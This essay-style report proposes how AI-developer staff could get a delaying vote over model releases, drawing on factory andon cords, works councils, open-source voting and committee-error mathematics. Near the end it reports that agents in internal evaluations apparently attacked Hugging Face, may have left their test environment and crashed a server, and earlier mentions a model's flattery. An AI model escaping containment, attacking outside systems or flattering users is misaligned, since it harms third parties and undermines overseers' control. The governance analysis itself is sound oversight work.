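| Protection for the objector | Managers expect people to pull the cord | The poll requires an answer from everyone | Nobody can overrule a valid veto |
| Quick route to a solution | A team leader comes at once | Specialists are on call | The author can revise the change |

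The default response to an unresolved objection probably matters most. In all three systems, the work stops, which gives the people who want to continue a reason to deal with the objection quickly. At OpenAI, leadership can launch against the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so the people who object have to persuade leadership not to launch. The company's 30-minute rule for the most serious security alerts is closer to the andon cord, because unresolved doubt leads to a pause.

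Giving people authority in advance also avoids an argument about who may stop the work. Stock exchanges go further and halt trading automatically when prices fall by an amount set beforehand. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people wrote that rule while they were calm, so nobody has to make the decision in a panic. An automatic halt works for a price, which everyone can see. It could also work for an AI model's score on an agreed test, but not for a tester's feeling that something is off.

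### When people don't use the power

Staff who have the right to stop work may not use it. Toyota and Ford had the same cord, but by the BBC's figures Ford's workers pulled it a thousand times less often, and they are unlikely to have seen a thousand times fewer problems. The Shingo Institute's *Psychological Safety* argues that besides being told to pull the cord, people need to feel safe from punishment and to see that speaking up leads to solutions.

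Many dangerous industries have "stop-work authority", a policy that lets any employee halt a job that looks unsafe. A column in the Journal of Petroleum Technology says that many front-line workers are still too reluctant to use it, however often managers tell them they can. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation. A safety specialist told SHRM, an HR association, that people also hold back because they are new to the job or because colleagues say the crew has always worked this way. These are mostly practitioners' impressions, but they fit the survey in which many AI workers said they had kept quiet about concerns in meetings.

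*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months of observation at a water company, during which Havinga went out with six repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found stopping easy when they could treat it as the best way to get the job done, and they did not think of it as a decision about safety.

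Written procedures made the crews consider stopping but rarely led them to do it. If a crew could not follow a procedure at a site, the next crew would probably have the same trouble, so stopping did not seem to make anyone safer. Havinga and colleagues suggest giving workers other ways to complete a job, which they can arrange themselves, instead of more rules and assertiveness training. The study defines stopping broadly, as not finishing a job as originally planned, and covers only six crews at one company.

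An AI developer could still easily try the advice. An engineer who can only approve or block a launch may well approve it. The same engineer might readily ask for another week with a small group of users, or for colleagues to run one more test on the model, because neither request sounds like an accusation.

A company can also practise stopping work. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a stop power nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". They want companies to test it in front of independent observers, or admit that they have never tested it. They also warn against treating the number of stops as a score, and prefer to count how many decisions changed after a challenge. By that measure, an andon pull that led to a repair is a success even if the line kept moving.

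### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A Toyota worker usually knows what a correct part looks like, but staff at an AI developer may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a fault, and a team leader can't settle that in 30 seconds. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the older mechanisms dealt with slower systems and with risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Checklists also depend on the thing being checked not reading them and planning around them, and an advanced AI model might do both.

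The Challenger engineers also could not prove that the O-rings would fail, but they knew that the forecast was far outside the conditions they had tested. Robert Ebeling, who called the first meeting at Thiokol, said they were "way below our data base". An AI developer could use the same kind of limit and hold a launch until someone has run the missing test. Staff might not be able to show that a model is dangerous, but they can usually show that nobody has tested it with a new tool or for runs of several days.

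Such a rule would not settle how much testing is enough, and some tests take far longer than a work cycle. A factory that stops a segment of its line loses a few minutes of production, but an AI company that waits a month may lose customers to a rival. Its managers would therefore be under more pressure to define the question so narrowly that nobody ever has grounds to say "no".

The other difficulty is recalling a release. Apache can't retrieve downloaded copies of a faulty release, but it can publish a corrected version, which most users have good reason to install. Someone who downloaded an open-weight AI model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one, so staff would have to stop the model before it is released.

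## Which rules would give staff a binding voice without paralysis?

None of the leading AI developers gives its staff a binding vote on releases. Universities, factories, hospitals and courts have tested most of the rules such a vote would need, but never all together.

| Model | Scope | Power | Deadline | If the body stays silent | Override | Enforcement | Known latency | Main route of capture |
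|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty senate (US) | Academic matters | Advice that boards should normally follow | Usually none | The proposal waits | President or board, with reasons | Custom, sometimes a union contract | 117 days on average at Kentucky | The president picks members or creates a rival committee |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Models with possible catastrophic risks | Advice | None published | Leadership can decide anyway | Chief executive | Company policy | Not published | Leadership appoints every member |
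| German works council | Systems that could monitor staff, and some others | Joint decision | None | The system stays off | Conciliation committee | Labour courts | Not published | The employer keeps a tool outside the council's rights |
| French works council | Important new technology | Delay | One to three months | Counts as a "no", but the employer can proceed | Employer, once time is up | Courts can suspend the tool | One to three months | The employer calls a rollout a pilot |
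| Dockworkers' contract | Semi-automated port equipment | Joint decision | None | The equipment stays out | Nobody while the contract lasts | The contract and the threat of a strike | Not published | Employers win changes at renewal |
| Duke's AI reviewers | Clinical prediction models | Veto at each checkpoint | None published | The model does not advance | None published | Health system policy | Not published | Management appoints the reviewers |
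| Andon cord | A fault at one station | Stops the line | End of the work cycle | The line keeps moving | Nobody, but a team leader can fix the fault | Factory practice | 5 to 30 seconds for most calls | Workers fear using it |
| Apache vote | Software changes and releases | Veto on changes, majority vote on releases | Usually 72 hours or more | Many changes pass, but a release needs three "yes" votes | Nobody, if the veto is valid | Project rules | About three days | Members exaggerate urgency to shorten a vote |

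Toyota and Apache act quickly partly because most work continues unless someone objects. A German employer has to wait for the works council to agree to a new system, even if nobody on the council objects to it.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board has more power than the company's advisory group. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed and had met no pushback. Its requests for more information had delayed models "many other times as well". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes this testimony but notes that the company has not explained when or why the committee used its power. The members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff. Still, Kolter's account is the best available evidence that a body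 inside a leading developer can delay models without paralysing the company.

### How many objectors should it take?

Suppose ten reviewers examine every release independently. Each objects to a safe release with probability 0.05 and to a dangerous one with probability 0.6. If k objections are enough to stop a release, the chance of a stop is:

P(stop) = Σ C(10, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(10 − j), summed from j = k to j = 10

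Here p is the chance that any given reviewer objects, and C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers out of ten. For a safe release, the formula gives a chance of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, that at least one reviewer objects.

| Objections needed | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99.99% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 94.5% |
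| 6 | Almost none | 63% |

If one objection were enough to block a release, the reviewers would stop two in five safe releases, and managers would soon look for a way around them. Requiring six objections, a simple majority, would let through more than a third of dangerous releases. Requiring three would stop nearly all the dangerous releases and very few of the safe ones.

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes, which include rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) applies the idea to committees, using the formula above but counting approvals instead of objections. It finds that a committee should require more than a simple majority of approvals if its members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good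 one, and if the average project would lose money. The first condition holds here, because each reviewer misses 40 percent of dangerous releases and objects to only 5 percent of safe ones. With ten reviewers, requiring three objections to stop a release is the same as requiring eight approvals to allow it.

The best number of objections to require for stopping a release also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one release in 20 is dangerous, three objections is best when letting a dangerous release through is roughly 5 to 130 times as harmful as stopping a safe one. Two is better when it is between about 130 and 3,800 times as harmful, and above that a single objection should be enough.

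Under a delaying veto, one worried reviewer should be able to pause a launch for a day, because a mistaken one-day pause does little harm compared with cancelling the launch. A longer hold should require more objections. For example, one objection could pause the launch for a day to investigate, and three could extend the pause by several days.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

The figures in the table are too optimistic, because real reviewers are not independent. Suppose all ten rely on the same test report, and for 30 percent of dangerous releases the danger does not appear in it. Those releases look like safe ones to the reviewers, so each reviewer has only a 5 percent chance of objecting. When the danger does appear in the report, that chance is about 84 percent. Each reviewer still objects to 60 percent of dangerous releases overall, but with a threshold of three objections,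 the panel now stops only about 70 percent of them, down from 98.8 percent.

Letting some reviewers run their own tests, or including people who have used the model in different ways, would help more than adding reviewers who all read the same report.

Pressure from management has a similar effect. If fear of career damage halved each reviewer's chance of objecting to a dangerous release, from 0.6 to 0.3, a panel that needed three objections would stop only 62 percent of such releases, while one that needed a single objection would stop 97 percent. Requiring few objections for a first pause therefore protects against intimidation as well as error.

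Sah and Stiglitz also assume that members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Staff who own shares, distrust the chief executive or want to protect their own project may not fit that assumption, and the formula can't predict how they would vote.

Discussion has drawbacks too. Sah and Stiglitz point out that the time a committee needs depends on how its members communicate. If each of ten reviewers needs ten minutes to explain their view to everyone at once, the exchange takes 100 minutes. If each has to tell every other member separately, it takes 900 minutes, or 15 hours. A group call is much quicker, but it lets a confident speaker influence everyone at once. The reviewers could reduce that influence by voting before the call as well as after it.

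### Where four proposals would put the power

Most developers have written down how they decide whether to release a model, but few have anyone whose job is to challenge that decision. In the December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent for clear go/no-go rules, but seven scored 10 percent or less for being able to push back on management. Four proposals would fill that gap in different places. A useful test of each is what would happen if testers became worried on Wednesday about a launch due on Friday.

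The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers the most detailed plan for company ownership. It recommends worker-run committees, voting shares for employees and councils that include members of the public. Its main example is the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which went public in 2021 with employee shares that carry ten votes each. Employees who held just over one share in 11 could outvote everyone else. That would give them a lot of power over who sits on the board, but shareholders don't vote on individual launches, so the testers would still have to persuade a manager on Wednesday.

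The same proposal includes a "golden share", held by an outside organisation that could stop the company if it violated its mission in specified ways. The holder could act by Friday if it had staff who could assess the evidence that quickly. But the power would belong to outsiders rather than staff, and the testers would need permission to contact them.

Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, proposes giving employees their own chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose top management together, and each could veto the company's main strategic decisions. Ferreras argues that regulators will always know less about AI than the people who build it, so companies should include those people's judgement in their decisions. Even in large German companies, where employees elect half of the supervisory board, the shareholders choose the chair, who has the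 deciding vote.

A chamber like this would be a much stronger check than any current safety committee, but it might not favour caution. If dismissing Altman in November 2023 had needed the agreement of both chambers, OpenAI's employees would almost certainly have blocked it, since more than 90 percent of them signed the letter demanding his return. Ferreras does not explain how the chambers would settle a disagreement in time for a fast deployment decision. She compares them to the British Parliament, where the House of Commons came to balance the House of Lords. Britain dealt with deadlock between those two houses in 1911 by replacing the Lords' veto over most bills with a power to delay them.

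Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could have a permanent "deployment committee" to review model releases. They warn that a board can't respond to emergencies if it can't call its own emergency meetings, and that an outside board would take longer to get information than an inside one. They also propose that no one should be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions, and that the company should fund the board indirectly, as Meta does by funding its Oversight Board's trust several years in advance.

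Choosing the wrong members can end a board before it starts work. Google closed its external AI council one week after announcing it, following protests over who was on it. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may check a model less carefully because they expect the board to do it. A staff panel would have the same problem if product teams treated its approval as a substitute for their own tests.

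*Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, comes closest to dealing with a Friday launch. It proposes three things: a named person who answers for each important decision, a supervisor inside the company with authority to stop certain actions, and two published figures showing how long each model took to build and how long it took to check. The supervisor could stop very large training runs, releases of very capable models, and agents working outside an isolated test environment. Several companies would pay for the supervisor's team through a pooled fund, so that no single company could punish the team by cutting its budget.

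Staff would play a smaller part in this system. They could challenge a decision before it was made, but only the supervisor could stop the launch. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names private, while the name of whoever overruled them would appear in the record. For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies only to publish who holds each power, the two figures, and what they must finish checking before the next step. A later contract would make the stop binding, and a law would make it permanent. Three of the four disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have some interest in companies adopting the idea.

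Their strongest proposal is that a company should announce in advance which checks it must complete before the next big step, so that unfinished work from one model does not carry over to the next. They call this backlog "review debt". If a company had promised to finish a test by Wednesday, it would have to explain on Friday why it was launching without that test.

### One possible design, hour by hour

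The design below combines parts of these proposals with rules from older institutions. No company has tried this combination, and the numbers are only reasonable starting points.

Technical staff, including contract testers, elect ten panel members and several alternates. Managers can't appoint or remove them, and members get working time and a small budget for tests. For each proposed deployment, a manager and a panel member separately categorize it by how hard it would be to undo. If they disagree, the stricter category applies.

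A small update to a model on the company's own servers can go to a few users immediately, but one objection delays wider release for 24 hours. Anything harder to undo, such as giving agents new permissions or using a model to build its successor, goes through the full procedure below. Because nobody can recall an open-weight release, the longer hold for one lasts ten days instead of three, and only the board can override it.

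Suppose the company wants to release an agent that can organise files on customers' computers. The team submits its proposal at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The team hands over the test results, a list of what nobody has tested and a plan for withdrawing the agent. The clock starts. |
| 1 | The manager and the panel member both judge the release hard to undo, because the agent can change customers' files. |
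| 1–24 | The ten members read the documents and try the agent separately. |
| 24 | They vote, and managers see only the totals. Nine have no objection. One finds the agent too eager but can't say exactly what is wrong. The launch pauses for 24 hours. |
| 25 | An engineer who works for the panel helps the objector turn the doubt into a test. |
| 40 | The test shows that the agent sometimes deletes files it should only have sorted. |
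| 46 | The members discuss the result on one call. |
| 48 | They vote again, and six object. Three would have been enough to hold the launch for up to 72 more hours. The panel asks for a repair and a repeat of the test. |
| 60 | The chief executive considers an override and decides to wait. |
| 96 | The repaired agent passes. The panel ends the hold, and the company launches on Friday morning. |

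With no objections, the company could have launched on Tuesday. If the repair had failed, the hold would have expired automatically at hour 120, on Saturday morning.

The chief executive could have overridden the panel at any point during the hold by answering the objection in a signed statement. The directors on the board's safety committee would then have had 12 hours to reverse the override, and the company would have had to publish a summary of the reasons at launch. The company must also publish a summary if managers let the hold expire without meeting the panel's condition. Only the directors can extend a hold beyond 72 hours.

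Two smaller rules prevent abuse of the deadline. The review period doesn't start until the documents are complete, so managers can't shorten the review by withholding a test report. And if fewer than eight members or alternates vote by the deadline, the launch goes ahead, so the panel can't delay it by failing to turn up.

Using the invented probabilities from earlier, a safe release would take about 35 hours on average. Every release needs the first 24 hours. In 40 percent of cases at least one reviewer objects, which adds another 24, and in 1.2 percent three or more object, which adds up to 72:

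24 + (0.40 × 24) + (0.012 × 72) ≈ 34.5 hours

This assumes that nobody changes their vote after the first pause. The review is short compared with the 25 days between OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026, and much of it could overlap with the company's other preparations.

### How well the evidence supports it

The best-supported parts of this design are the deadline and the rule that it starts only when the documents are complete. Both come from French law, and French courts have suspended AI projects after employers skipped the consultation. Those cases concerned workplace tools, though, and nobody has tested such a rule on a model release.

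Giving the objector an engineer to help investigate copies the role of Toyota's team leaders, who have solved problems this way for decades. A vague doubt about a model is harder to investigate than a loose bolt, so a day may not be enough. The GPT-4o testers, for example, might have spent a pause testing the model's tone and missed its flattery.

The written override has precedents. The 1966 Statement calls for boards to give reasons, and NASA's head openly overruled two "no-go" votes before the shuttle launch of July 2006.

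Hospitals such as Duke give low-risk tools a lighter review, which supports sorting decisions by reversibility. Kolter's testimony suggests that short holds are workable inside an AI developer, but it concerns directors, and managers have more reason to obey directors than an elected panel.

Electing the reviewers has the weakest support. Faculty elections make a senate more independent of the president, but that isn't evidence that staff would elect people who are good at spotting dangerous models. The hospital bodies that can stop a tool rely on appointed experts. A developer could test the idea by asking an elected panel and an appointed one to review the same past releases, without telling either panel how the releases turned out.

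The panel also needs a hold built into the release software to avoid being bypassed, as the joint safety board was over GPT-4 in India. The hold would lift only when the deadline has passed or someone has signed an override. OpenAI already uses an automatic stop in training. According to 日本時事新聞, it trains models offline, and the work stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

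### Will rivals wait?

Executives will object that competitors won't wait for a staff panel to finish. OpenAI previously promised not to release any model above "medium" risk, but its rules now let it lower its requirements after a rival's release (Fortune, 2025).

A delay of one to five days would rarely decide such a race. OpenAI accepted a longer delay when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns raised by its own researchers (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). If a company launched a model every 25 days and each review added 35 hours, the delays would total about three weeks a year, even with no overlap between reviews and other work. Losing three weeks matters, but a company that developed its next model during the reviews would lose less time.

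The objection is stronger against long holds. A company that stops for six months while its rivals continue may lose its lead without making anyone much safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want binding limits on training and release to take effect only after a set number of companies have signed up, just as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. A developer could adopt the short hold alone and leave the long one to such an agreement. If a rival launched first, the chief executive could cite the launch as a reason to override the hold, but would have to do so publicly.

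### Shares and secrets

Most employees own shares, so the fear of losing money can make every reviewer less likely to object, as management pressure does. The company could pay panel members in cash for new work during their term and bar them from trading its shares, but many would still own a lot of shares from earlier years. The panel could also reserve two or three seats for people without shares, such as contract testers. Under the one-objection rule, any of them could start a pause.

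Leaks are a more serious worry. Showing ten elected reviewers an unreleased model's weaknesses could give ten more people the chance to leak them to attackers or competitors. But many of the reviewers would already have access through their jobs, and a contract could bind them to the same confidentiality as German works council members.

Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that publishing who can stop a launch carries some risk, because it tells outsiders whom to threaten or bribe. One compromise is to publish the panel's rules and the number of objections, tell employees who the members are, and keep the technical evidence private. Members should also be able to take concerns to outside evaluators the company has already approved. Otherwise, a reviewer who loses a vote may have to choose between staying silent and leaking.

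### Directors' duties and the public

Company directors have a legal duty to supervise the company and can't simply hand that duty to staff. Schuett and colleagues note that the law may limit how much power a company can transfer. A full staff veto might well exceed that limit. A hold of a few days, which an executive can override and directors can review, is much safer legally because the board keeps the final decision.

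At OpenAI, the directors' duties may even favour a hold. To get permission for its restructuring, the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. Under that agreement, it would be hard to defend a director who rejected a safety hold only because it would lower the share price. However, according to Not For Private Gain, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, so the committee may struggle to oppose management.

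The objection that staff lack a public mandate is harder to answer. The Collective Intelligence Project admits that employees "cannot necessarily be relied on to act in the public interest". It suggests juries of experts to judge when a model's social effects have become unacceptable, and councils that include members of the public for the most divisive questions.

Such a council could not meet in time for most launches, but it could set the panel's priorities once or twice a year. For instance, it could decide that any model able to give medical advice to children must go through the full procedure. Reviewers would then apply a rule that people outside the company had helped write.

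Elected governments have a better claim to represent the public than staff do, and they can act on a single release. Because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6 and seek approval for each customer's access, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). But officials may have political reasons for favouring some customers, and they depend on the company for much of what they know about the model. A staff panel could supply some of that knowledge.

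A panel that can only delay a launch also needs less of a mandate than one that decides whether it happens. If the panel wrongly delays a launch, the public waits a few more days for a useful product, but the panel can't force a dangerous one on anybody.

### What if managers rename the decision?

A manager could not avoid this panel by calling a launch an experiment, because the category depends on how hard the change would be to undo. But a manager could still split one large change into ten small ones. To prevent this, the two people who sort the proposals compare each model with the last version the panel reviewed, so a series of small changes eventually triggers a full review.

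The panel's scope needs the same precision. OpenAI's safety committee has a right of approval over the company's actions on "safety and security", but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained what the phrase covers. For almost any launch, managers and directors could disagree about whether it applies.

The hardest decisions to cover are those nobody thinks of as deployments. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were taking part in internal evaluations. On 27 June 2026, staff linked suspicious activity to one of these evaluations but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and restarted the evaluations three days later.

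A panel that reviewed only launches would never have seen any of this, so the design also needs a rule for running systems. Any panel member on call could pause an agent that may have left its test environment, and restarting it would count as a new deployment. On 7 July, that rule would have required a review before the evaluations resumed. It might have helped less on 27 June, because the people who investigated the activity did not think it was serious enough to stop.
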